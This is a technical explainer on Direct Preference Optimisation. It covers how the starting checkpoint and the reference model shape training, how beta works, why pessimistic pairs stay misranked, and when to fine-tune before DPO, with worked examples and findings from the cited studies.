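# Choosing the starting checkpoint and the reference model in Direct Preference Optimisation

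## What DPO trains, and the two jobs of the supervised checkpoint

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge preferred one answer to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to these preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward. DPO replaces both steps with one loss function that an ordinary fine-tuning script can minimise. Developers still use it, though less for frontier models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models with a stage of DPO or a close variant, and says the method can produce a solid model but not the best one.

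Every DPO run needs a model to start from and a reference model to measure against. The usual recipe uses one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) for both. The method doesn't require this, and the two choices affect the result in different ways.

### Answers, preferences and distance

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Such products are vanishingly small, so people work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

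$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi$ is the model. The model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

The example from here on is one pair of answers, scored by a supervised model. The chosen answer (the better one) has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −120, and the rejected answer has 80 tokens and a log-probability of −116. The difference is −4, so the model is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. This is because the chosen answer is longer. Its tokens are more probable on average, with a log-probability of −1.20 per token compared with −1.45 for the rejected answer, but DPO uses the totals.

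Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over demonstrations. It teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and format its replies. Preference pairs add information about worse answers, which the demonstrations lack.

Turning pairs into a training signal takes a statistical model of the judge. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that each answer has a hidden numerical reward $r$ and that the judge picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ with probability

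$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being preferred when the reward gap is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 2; with no gap, either response is equally likely to be preferred. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this.

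The last component is a measure of distance between models. A policy trained only to maximise reward drifts towards text on which the reward estimates are no longer accurate, or collapses onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, using the KL divergence as the penalty. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, explains how to estimate it by sampling an answer from the policy, summing the answer's token log-probabilities under each model, and subtracting the reference's total from the policy's. The average difference over many answers is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

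### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of distance from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to this problem, which earlier work had found. Written out, the KL term is an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing everything by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

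$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, repairs that, and costs only a term that no choice of policy can alter. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions match, so the best policy is

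$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then normalised. An answer that the reference makes very improbable therefore needs a large reward to become common.

As it stands the formula is useless for training, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer anyone could write. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

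$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ terms are equal and cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can read off two models. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-probability of the judge's actual choice gives the DPO loss for one pair:

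$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)}_{\text{policy margin}} - \underbrace{\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big)}_{\text{reference margin}}\big]\Big)$$

DPO increases the relative margin, which is the whole bracket. In the example, the reference margin is −4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, explains that without subtracting the reference margin, the loss could reward a policy for preferences that the starting model already had.

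The derivation assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, which is not true in practice. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the match between rewards and policies for "tabular" policies, which have a separate adjustable entry for every answer. Neural networks are not tabular, because changing the weights for one answer changes the probabilities of others. The closed form is best read as DPO's target, which a real run may miss.

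The loss also constrains only the gap between the two answers, so the chosen answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. Suppose that training takes the log-probabilities of the example pair from −120 and −116 to −125 and −131. The policy margin rises from −4 to +6 and the relative margin from 0 to 10, so the loss falls, yet the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer. Lambert shows the chosen answer's log-probability drifting down in a real run on a small Olmo model, and the documentation of the most common open-source implementation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, describes pushing down the rejected answer as the typical way the margin widens.

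### One checkpoint, two jobs

A standard DPO run uses the supervised checkpoint in two ways. Its weights initialise the model being trained, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, whose log-probabilities the loss subtracts.

The second job, serving as the reference, takes little computation. The reference contributes two numbers for each pair, −120 and −116 in the example, and the loss uses only their difference. Because these numbers don't change during an ordinary run, a practitioner can compute them once, store them and remove the reference from memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

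The initialisation does not appear in the DPO loss, and in an idealised setting it does not affect the optimum either. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimum when the list of possible answers is finite and every answer has some chance of entering the data. That optimum depends only on the preferences, how answers are sampled, beta and the reference model.

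Real training differs greatly from this setting. A dataset usually contains only two of the many possible answers to each prompt, and a run makes a few passes over it at a low learning rate. The loss doesn't directly constrain any other answer, so much of the finished model's behaviour comes from its initial weights. The initialisation therefore matters because training is short and the data are sparse, while the reference matters because it is part of the formula.

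Using one checkpoint for both jobs is customary. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) describes the arrangement as typical, and Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, calls it "a usual practice, if not the practice". Rafailov and colleagues did it because, in their outline, the reference model also writes the answers that people then compare, so the reference matches the data. When they had pairs but not the model that wrote them, as with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, they built a substitute by fine-tuning a pretrained model, Pythia-2.8B, on the chosen answers alone, and used it as both starting point and reference. Most practitioners today download pairs that a mixture of other models wrote, so the original justification holds only loosely.

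The starting checkpoint and the reference can be different models. Hugging Face's trainer takes them as separate arguments, `model` and `ref_model`, and uses the initial policy as the reference only if the user omits `ref_model`. One could start from an improved checkpoint and keep the old one as the reference, or keep the same starting checkpoint and use a stronger model as the reference. When training runs in several rounds, the output of the first round can also become the reference for the second, an option Wolfe mentions for RLHF.

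### Which way beta works

A higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference, because beta scales the objective's penalty for moving away from it. The same effect appears in the closed-form solution, where a large beta shrinks the exponent $r/\beta$ and leaves the reference probabilities nearly unchanged.

People often state the effect of beta backwards, and some of the documentation is confusing. The code in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix correctly describes beta as controlling the "strength of KL penalty". Hugging Face's page correctly says in its list of settings that "Higher β means less deviation from the reference model", but elsewhere calls beta the strength of the preference signal. The manual for EasyDeL, another training library, goes further and says that higher values make training "focus more on preference matching".

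The confusion has a real source, because beta also scales the loss. With $m$ for the relative margin, the gradient on one pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

At the start $m$ is zero and the factor in front is $\beta/2$ in size. That is 0.05 for a beta of 0.1 and 0.25 for a beta of 0.5, so the higher beta gives a larger gradient on the first step, though optimisers such as AdamW and RMSprop cancel much of this difference by rescaling gradients by their typical size. With the higher beta, the gradient also fades at a smaller relative margin. The loss puts the chosen answer at 88% when $\beta m$ reaches 2. With a beta of 0.1 that takes a relative margin of 20, so the policy margin in the example has to climb from −4 to +16. A beta of 0.5 needs a relative margin of only 4, which leaves the policy margin at 0, where the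 policy favours neither answer.

The meaning of $\beta$ varies between papers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* writes $1/\beta$ where most papers write $\beta$, so a higher value there holds the model less closely to the reference. It therefore helps to check a paper's formula before copying its value of $\beta$. The values that work depend on the reference and have to be found by experiment.

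### A check on the first step

When the policy and the reference are the same model, the relative margin of every pair is zero before the first update. In the example it is −4 − (−4) = 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is

$$-\ln 0.5 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

whatever the value of beta and however good or bad the checkpoint. The tutorial site walkinglabs uses this to explain why DPO logs tend to open near 0.69. It works just as well as a test of the set-up.

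In this situation, the original DPO loss starts at 0.693, with half of its maximum gradient weight on every pair. Cho's otherwise useful post wrongly says that this loss would be very close to zero, so that the model learns very little. That is true of the hinge-shaped variant he analyses, which starts at zero.

An initial loss clearly different from 0.693 means that the two models give different margins on the data, which is sometimes intended. If the example's reference margin stays at −4 but training starts from a better checkpoint with a margin of −1, the relative margin is 3 and the loss on that pair, at a beta of 0.1, starts at 0.554. With the original starting checkpoint and a stronger reference whose margin is +2, it starts at 1.037. If the models were not meant to differ, the likely causes are a wrong checkpoint path, active dropout, or stored reference values computed with a different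 prompt template or length limit.

The check also detects a missing reference. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) prints the DPO loss without reference terms. Code that followed that formula would give the example pair a first loss of 0.913 at a beta of 0.1 and 2.127 at a beta of 0.5, and a first loss that changes with beta always indicates an error.

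Hugging Face's trainer by default reports an average over ten steps, so the user has to switch on logging of the first step to see the exact loss. The loss can also be 0.693 when the policy and reference differ, because a reference that lowers both answers' log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. The user should therefore check that `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` are both zero as well. Each is beta times the difference between the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities for that answer. The logged accuracy is uninformative at this point because every pair is a tie.

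### The shared test bed

Much of the evidence on these choices comes from one experimental set-up, which the Zephyr project made popular in 2023. The supervised stage uses UltraChat, a large set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. The preference stage uses UltraFeedback, whose common version has about 64,000 prompts, each with two answers that GPT-4 scored as better and worse. For example, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) applies DPO on UltraFeedback to Zephyr's supervised checkpoint, a Mistral 7B model trained on UltraChat. Although the models are old, researchers still use them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the Zephyr checkpoints alongside a newer one from the Tulu 3 project.

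Most of these studies report AlpacaEval 2 results. The benchmark has about 800 prompts, and GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each with one GPT-4 wrote. Judges of this kind favour long answers, so the benchmark includes a length-controlled win rate, which estimates and removes the effect of length. Liu and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between this score and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers. Arena-Hard, the other common test, uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users and also has a judge model compare the answers.

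An automatic judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings across many different models and still be unfair between two versions of the same model. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements of summaries with those of human volunteers, using one fixed opponent. People preferred the DPO model's summaries to the opponent's 58% of the time and the supervised model's 43% of the time, a gap of 15 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was 20 points under a plain prompt and 22 under a prompt that also asked for concision. The human samples were small (272 and 122), so the difference between the human and GPT-4 gaps may be noise, but it favours DPO. Changing the prompt alone moved DPO's win rate under GPT-4 from 47% to 54%.

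GPT-4 scored the training pairs, and in AlpacaEval 2 it also wrote the baseline answers and judges the comparisons, so part of any gain there may come from a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences. With 800 prompts and a win rate of 16%, the standard error is about 1.3 points if each prompt is treated as an independent win or loss, and this leaves out variation between training runs. A lead of a point or two in a single run is therefore weak evidence for one checkpoint or reference over another.

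## How the reference model limits what DPO can reach

The closed-form solution shows how far DPO can move a pair from where the reference puts it. Dividing the optimal probability of the chosen answer by that of the rejected one cancels $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{policy margin at the optimum}} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{reference margin}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

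At the optimum, then, DPO has added the reward gap divided by beta to the reference margin, and nothing else.

### The odds for one pair

In the example, the reference margin is −4, so the optimal policy favours the chosen answer only if the reward gap divided by beta exceeds 4. Suppose the reward gap is 1, meaning 73% of judgements favour the chosen answer. A beta of 0.1 adds 10 to the margin, which brings it to +6 and makes the optimal policy about 400 times as likely to write the chosen answer as the rejected one. A beta of 0.25 adds 4 and produces an exact tie. A beta of 0.5 adds only 2, which leaves the margin at −2. The optimal policy is then still about 7 times as likely to write the rejected answer, down from about 55 times for the reference model.

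Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the same result in terms of the judges. If a share $\alpha$ of them prefer the chosen answer, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This version shows how much agreement among judges it takes to overturn the reference's ordering of the example pair:

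| Beta | Optimal policy margin when the reward gap is 1 | Share of judges at which the optimum is a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +96 | 51% |
| 0.1 | +6 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | −2 | 88% |
| 1 | −3 | 98% |

With a beta of 0.01, almost any majority of the judges is enough, but with a beta of 1 they have to be nearly unanimous. The required agreement depends only on the product of beta and the reference margin, so a pair with a reference margin of −40 needs the same 98% agreement at a beta of 0.1 as the example pair does at a beta of 1.

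A policy may not need to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one to be good. The chosen answer in the example is less probable only because it is longer, and each exact answer has a probability below one in $10^{50}$, so no user will ever see either. A policy can get much better at writing answers like the chosen one while still ranking this pair incorrectly. Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because it shows what the training does, and they don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

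### Answers the reference almost never writes

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward, because it multiplies the reference probability by a finite number. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points this out. Language models never output an exact zero, because of how they turn scores into probabilities, so in practice a low reference probability makes an answer harder to reach, but not impossible. If a good answer's log-probability under the reference is 30 below that of a mediocre one, then at a beta of 0.1 the good answer needs a reward 3 higher to become equally likely. That gap corresponds to judges preferring the good answer 95% of the time. At a beta of 0.5 the gap has to be 15, which corresponds to judges preferring the mediocre answer in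 only about one comparison in three million.

Kim and colleagues distinguish the limit set by the reference model from the problem of answers missing from the data. The loss gives no signal about missing answers. Adding pairs that contain a good answer provides that signal, but the answer's low probability under the reference model still counts against it.

In their theory, one gradient step leaves the probability of an answer outside the data unchanged. When Kim and colleagues took a single step on a single pair with a real network, however, an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. A reference can therefore make one particular wording very improbable without preventing DPO from learning the behaviour it expresses.

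### How the gradient fades on pessimistic pairs

The same limit appears during training, as a gradient that weakens. Suppose a share $p$ of the judgements on a pair favour the chosen answer, and write $m$ for the relative margin. Each judgement in favour pushes the policy margin up with weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$, and each judgement against pushes it down with weight $\sigma(\beta m)$. The net push is

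$$p\,\sigma(-\beta m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\beta m) = p - \sigma(\beta m)$$

The gradient is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$, which means the relative margin $m$ equals the reward gap divided by $\beta$. This is the optimum described earlier. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that a gradient step makes an answer more probable if that answer wins more often in the data than the current policy implies.

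Most datasets hold one judgement per pair, so $p$ is 1 and the push is $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as training proceeds but never reaches zero. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects what they call pessimistic pairs, where the reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability. The push depends on how far the policy has improved on the reference, and a policy can improve a good deal on a bad reference and still rank the pair wrongly. They call the resulting loss of signal "premature satisfaction". In their example, $\beta$ is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1, so the push has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 while the pair is still in the wrong order.

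That illustration uses a much higher beta than Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which tried 0.01 and 0.1 for the standard losses. In the running example, the policy margin reaches 0 when the relative margin is 4. The gradient weight at that point is 0.49 for a beta of 0.01, 0.40 for 0.1 and 0.02 for 1. So at the two values from the experiments, the example pair keeps at least 80% of its initial weight until the policy margin reaches 0. The effect is severe only when beta times the size of the reference margin is large, say above 2 or 3.

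Margins that large are not exotic, because the log-probabilities are totals over whole answers. A difference of 0.1 per token between two answers of 400 tokens comes to 40. To see what this costs, assume that every step raises the policy margin in proportion to the gradient weight. The number of steps needed to gain a relative margin of $m$ is then proportional to

$$m + \frac{e^{\beta m} - 1}{\beta}$$

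At a beta of 0.1, raising the policy's log-probability margin from −4 to 0 takes 8.9 units of time, compared with 8 if the gradient weight stayed constant. Raising it from −40 to 0 takes 576 units, compared with 80. The distance is ten times as large, but the time is 65 times as long. Real optimisers don't behave this simply, but the exponential term explains why a run can correct mild errors in the reference and barely reduce large ones.

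Whether the fading gradient does harm also depends on the labels, because fading helps when the judge has labelled a pair wrongly. Yuan and colleagues proposed HyPO, a loss that treats a pessimistic reference as neutral, as a remedy for the fading, but they concede that it may amplify noise where the reference is right and the label is wrong. Chen and colleagues noticed that the easiest pairs to learn generally have less ambiguous labels.

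### How often reference models rank pairs wrongly

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of open models with up to about 7 billion parameters on several preference datasets, using samples of 1,000 examples. On the test split of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, all 14 reported models gave the chosen answer the higher total probability on 45% to 47% of pairs. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, did about as well as Llama 2 7B. On a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same models reached 66% to 80%, so ranking accuracy depends heavily on the data.

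Length probably explains much of why the score falls below 50%, since people tend to prefer longer answers and every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. When Chen and colleagues compared average log-probabilities per token instead, accuracy on the Helpful and Harmless test pairs rose to between 49% and 53%, about what guessing would give. DPO uses the totals, so these pairs still count as pessimistic in its loss, whatever the cause.

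Chen and colleagues' UltraFeedback figures are not comparable with scores on pairs of answers. The full dataset has four answers per prompt, and they counted a success only if a model put all four in the right order. The Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo models did this on fewer than 2% of prompts, which is worse than the roughly 4% expected from guessing among the 24 possible orders.

Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins over the whole UltraFeedback training split for three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pretrained model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and a version they trained further with SimPO, a preference loss that uses no reference model. The stronger models were pessimistic on fewer pairs, but about 45% of pairs remained pessimistic even under the SimPO-trained model. A better reference evidently reduces the problem but does not come close to removing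 it.

Length probably inflates this number too, because SimPO training uses the average log-probability per token, whereas Yuan and colleagues measured totals. In the example pair, the chosen answer leads by 0.25 per token but trails by 4 overall. A SimPO-trained model could rank such a pair as it was trained to and still count as pessimistic.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers doesn't fix the ranking either. Chen and colleagues tried this with several pretrained models and found no significant gain in ranking accuracy. This didn't surprise them, because a model that sees only chosen answers learns nothing about how they compare with the rejected ones.

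### Why DPO flips so few of them

The odds formula can be used to calculate how well DPO could do with a given reference. Chen and colleagues define "idealised ranking accuracy" as the share of pairs that the exact optimum would rank correctly, given the reference, beta and the true proportion of judges who prefer each answer. They computed it on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and answers for which several people rated each pair. For Zephyr's DPO model, the optimum would rank between 90% and 100% of pairs correctly, depending on beta, with a median of 99%. The actual model ranked 42% correctly. By the per-token measure, the actual model ranked 54% correctly, while the optimum would rank 86% to 100% correctly.

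The ideal figures are probably too high. Where all the raters of a pair agreed, Chen and colleagues entered a share just below 100%, which implies a huge reward gap in the formula. Agreement among a few people is much weaker evidence than that, a distinction they acknowledge for single raters. But this can't explain the whole difference between 42% and 90%. Ranking accuracy was low for models like Zephyr because training stopped far short of the optimum the reference allowed, not because that optimum was low.

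Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs during training. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. The training loss still fell steadily, mostly because the margins widened on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

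Chen and colleagues also prove that the loss on a pair must fall to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ before the model ranks the pair correctly, where $c$ is the size of the negative reference margin. For the example pair at a beta of 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.513. With a reference margin of −40, it would have to fall to 0.018. They conclude that even mild ranking errors in the reference can make correction virtually impossible. That seems too strong for errors like the one in the example, which require only a modest fall, but it is fair for long answers with large margins.

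These runs also confound the starting point with the reference, because one checkpoint served as both. A policy that starts at a margin of −40 and moves by 5 during a short run will still rank the pair wrongly, whatever reference margin the loss subtracts. The low flip rate shows that DPO rarely moves a policy far enough to change a pair's ranking, but it doesn't by itself show that the reference term is the cause.

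Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the reference term. They multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 is ordinary DPO and 0 removes the reference, and trained a Pythia 2.8B model at each of nine settings. GPT-4 then judged 500 answers from each model. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the trained weights stayed close to the starting weights. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. If so, some of the ranking accuracy that DPO loses by using a reference model would not be worth gaining.

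Yuan and colleagues also hold the starting checkpoint fixed in their comparison. Llama 3 8B, trained on UltraFeedback at a beta of 0.01, ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly after DPO and 60.4% after training with the clipped reference. At that beta, a reference margin of −4 hardly changes the gradient, so the gain presumably came from pairs with margins around −100. The 4.5-point gain, from one run, suggests that the reference term accounts for a real but fairly small part of the misranked pairs.

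### References that have lost rare behaviours

A ranking error involves two answers that the reference can produce. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines references that have nearly stopped producing some kinds of answer. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's output, tends to preserve common behaviours and drop rare ones. Developers often distil first and then run preference training on the small model, because that is cheaper. Cha and Cho argue for doing the preference training first. They call a model's coverage of the full range of behaviours its "recall", and the problem with a distilled reference the "low-recall trap".

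One controlled experiment replaces language with points on a plane. The true distribution is a mixture of eight round clusters. A six-cluster model fitted to samples from it serves as the broad reference, and a model with only three or four clusters, distilled from the six-cluster one, serves as the narrow reference. Preference training then pushes each model towards one chosen cluster, using a reward that depends on the distance to its centre. In the illustrated case, distillation to four clusters left the plausibility of the model's samples almost unchanged, but the average log-density the model assigned to points from the true distribution fell from −2.01 to −2.96. Before any preference training, the six-cluster model also put more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model.

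Cha and Cho repeated each setting with 20 seeds, for DPO and for two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Training the broad model first and then distilling gave higher reward and a tighter concentration on the target than the reverse order in nearly all settings. It also gave more consistent results across seeds when DPO drew fresh samples from the current policy. With a fixed set of pairs, results varied across seeds about equally for the two orders. Cha and Cho present the results as plots, so there is no single number for the size of the advantage.

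The language-model experiment has the same structure. Cha and Cho treated SmolLM2 1.7B as the true distribution and trained a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 on 10 million texts sampled from it. They distilled that model into one with 135 million parameters, sampling at a temperature of 0.95 instead of 1.0 to favour probable text. Another 135-million-parameter model, distilled at a temperature of 0.8, served as the judge, and the chosen text in each pair was the one to which it assigned a higher probability. DPO ran for 2,000 rounds with a beta of 0.7 and new pairs in each round. Over three seeds, the small model distilled after preference training scored higher on reward and on closeness to the judge's distribution, with less variation. The model distilled before preference training kept marginally better overall coverage.

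It is less clear how much this shows about the reference, because the two orders also differ in the starting weights and in the size of the model that goes through preference training. Starting from the 135-million-parameter model and using the 360-million-parameter one as the reference would separate these effects. The setting is also artificial, as Cha and Cho acknowledge, with small models, a noiseless judge, and the single word "The" as the only prompt.

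Their explanation for DPO is also flawed. They argue that if the reference gives the chosen answer a tiny probability, the reference term brings the loss close to 0 even while the policy margin is around 0, so the gradient vanishes and the model learns nothing from the pair. The arithmetic is right, but *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), a study of preference distillation, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) both point out that a standard run starts with a relative margin of 0 on every pair. A pair with a reference margin of −30 therefore starts with a policy margin of −30 too, and has as much weight as any other pair at that point.

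How quickly the training signal fades depends on beta. At Cha and Cho's value of 0.7, the weight on that pair halves by the time the policy margin has risen from −30 to about −28.4. At a beta of 0.1, the weight doesn't halve until the margin reaches −19. A rare behaviour therefore loses its training signal long before it becomes common, and almost at once when beta is 0.7. This is a severe form of premature satisfaction. The gradient vanishes from the first step only if the policy starts from a broader model than the reference. If the policy margin on that −30 pair started at 0, the pair's initial weight at a beta of 0.1 would be 0.05 instead of 0.5.

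Cha and Cho also describe a "sampling trap", an explanation that doesn't depend on gradients and fits their results better. In all their DPO experiments, the policy or the initial reference generated the answers. A model that has lost a behaviour seldom produces examples of it, so the judge seldom has one to choose and DPO has little to reinforce. The trap is less of a danger with downloaded pairs written by a mixture of other models, since those may well contain the missing behaviour. The remaining obstacle is the low probability that the reference assigns to that behaviour.

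### When the labels leave no room for doubt

All the limits so far assume a finite reward gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that if judges always prefer one answer to the other, the Bradley-Terry model can match them only with an infinite gap. Dividing that gap by any beta leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however much the reference favoured it. On this argument, the danger for such a pair is that DPO ignores the reference, not that the reference limits DPO.

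Judges are rarely unanimous, but a dataset with few judgements per pair can make them look so. Suppose 80% of judges would prefer the chosen answer in the example, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. At a beta of 0.5, the optimal policy margin is −1.2, so the policy should still rank the rejected answer higher. If the dataset records a single judgement in favour of the chosen answer, the observed share is 100% and the optimal margin for that dataset is infinite. Asking three judges only partly solves this, because all three would favour the chosen answer about half the time.

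Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three possible answers and one recorded preference for each pair. After 18,000 training steps, the model trained with DPO put all its probability on the answer that won both its comparisons, at every beta they tried. They suggest that RLHF is less prone to this because its separate reward model never fits such labels perfectly, which keeps the difference in reward between answers finite.

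*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to datasets in which every answer appears in only one pair. If the policy can adjust each answer's probability separately, every optimum of the DPO loss makes the relative margin infinite, for any beta above zero. Beta affects only how fast training approaches that limit. The paper also shows that some of these optima give almost no probability to even the chosen answers and put nearly all of it on text that appears nowhere in the data. This is the extreme form of the drift in which both answers lose probability and the rejected one loses it faster.

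These results and the odds formula are compatible because they describe different optima. The formula with a finite gap gives the optimum for the judges' true preferences, while Azar et al. and Fisch et al. describe the optimum for a finite list of labels that a flexible enough model can fit perfectly. A real network falls somewhere between these cases because it shares its weights across all prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel, much as several judgements on one pair would. The finite-gap formula is probably the better guide for prompts outside the training set.

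Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), a loss that keeps the reference's influence even when labels are unanimous. It aims for a fixed relative margin of $1/(2\beta)$, which prevents the runaway optimum but makes the reference's limit a hard one. At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, which would take the example pair from −4 to +1. A pair with a reference margin of −40 would stop at −35. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference margin is below $-1/(2\beta)$, a policy that reaches zero IPO loss on the pair must rank it wrongly.

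Ordinary DPO runs stop far too early to reach an infinite margin. Yuan and colleagues trained for one pass over about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, so they made fewer than 500 updates, and each pair contributed to only one of them. Azar and colleagues trained on just three pairs for 18,000 steps. In a short run, the reference margin mainly determines how far the policy has to move, and the gradient weakens as it moves. Longer training moves the policy further, but in Chen and colleagues' five-epoch Pythia run, ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise.

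## Preparing and selecting the supervised checkpoint

An ordinary DPO run makes only a few hundred small updates, so the finished model keeps most of the behaviour of its starting checkpoint. Before the run, a developer has to decide whether to do supervised training, what data to use for it, and which saved checkpoint to start DPO from.

### Whether to fine-tune before DPO

For models that write open-ended answers, the evidence favours supervised training before DPO. The classic result is an ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) on Mistral 7B in *Zephyr* (2023). The model trained with DPO alone scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten, and won 31% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval. One epoch of supervised training followed by one epoch of DPO raised these scores to 7.00 and 86%. The final Zephyr model had one supervised epoch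 and three DPO epochs, and reached 7.34 and 91%. These win rates are from the original AlpacaEval. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 are far lower because its baseline answers are much stronger.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question or stop when the answer is complete. DPO does little to teach either behaviour, because its loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one, and it can fall while both become less probable. In the standard set-up, skipping the supervised stage also makes the pretrained model the reference, so an ablation that skips this stage can't show whether a poor result came from the starting weights or from the reference.

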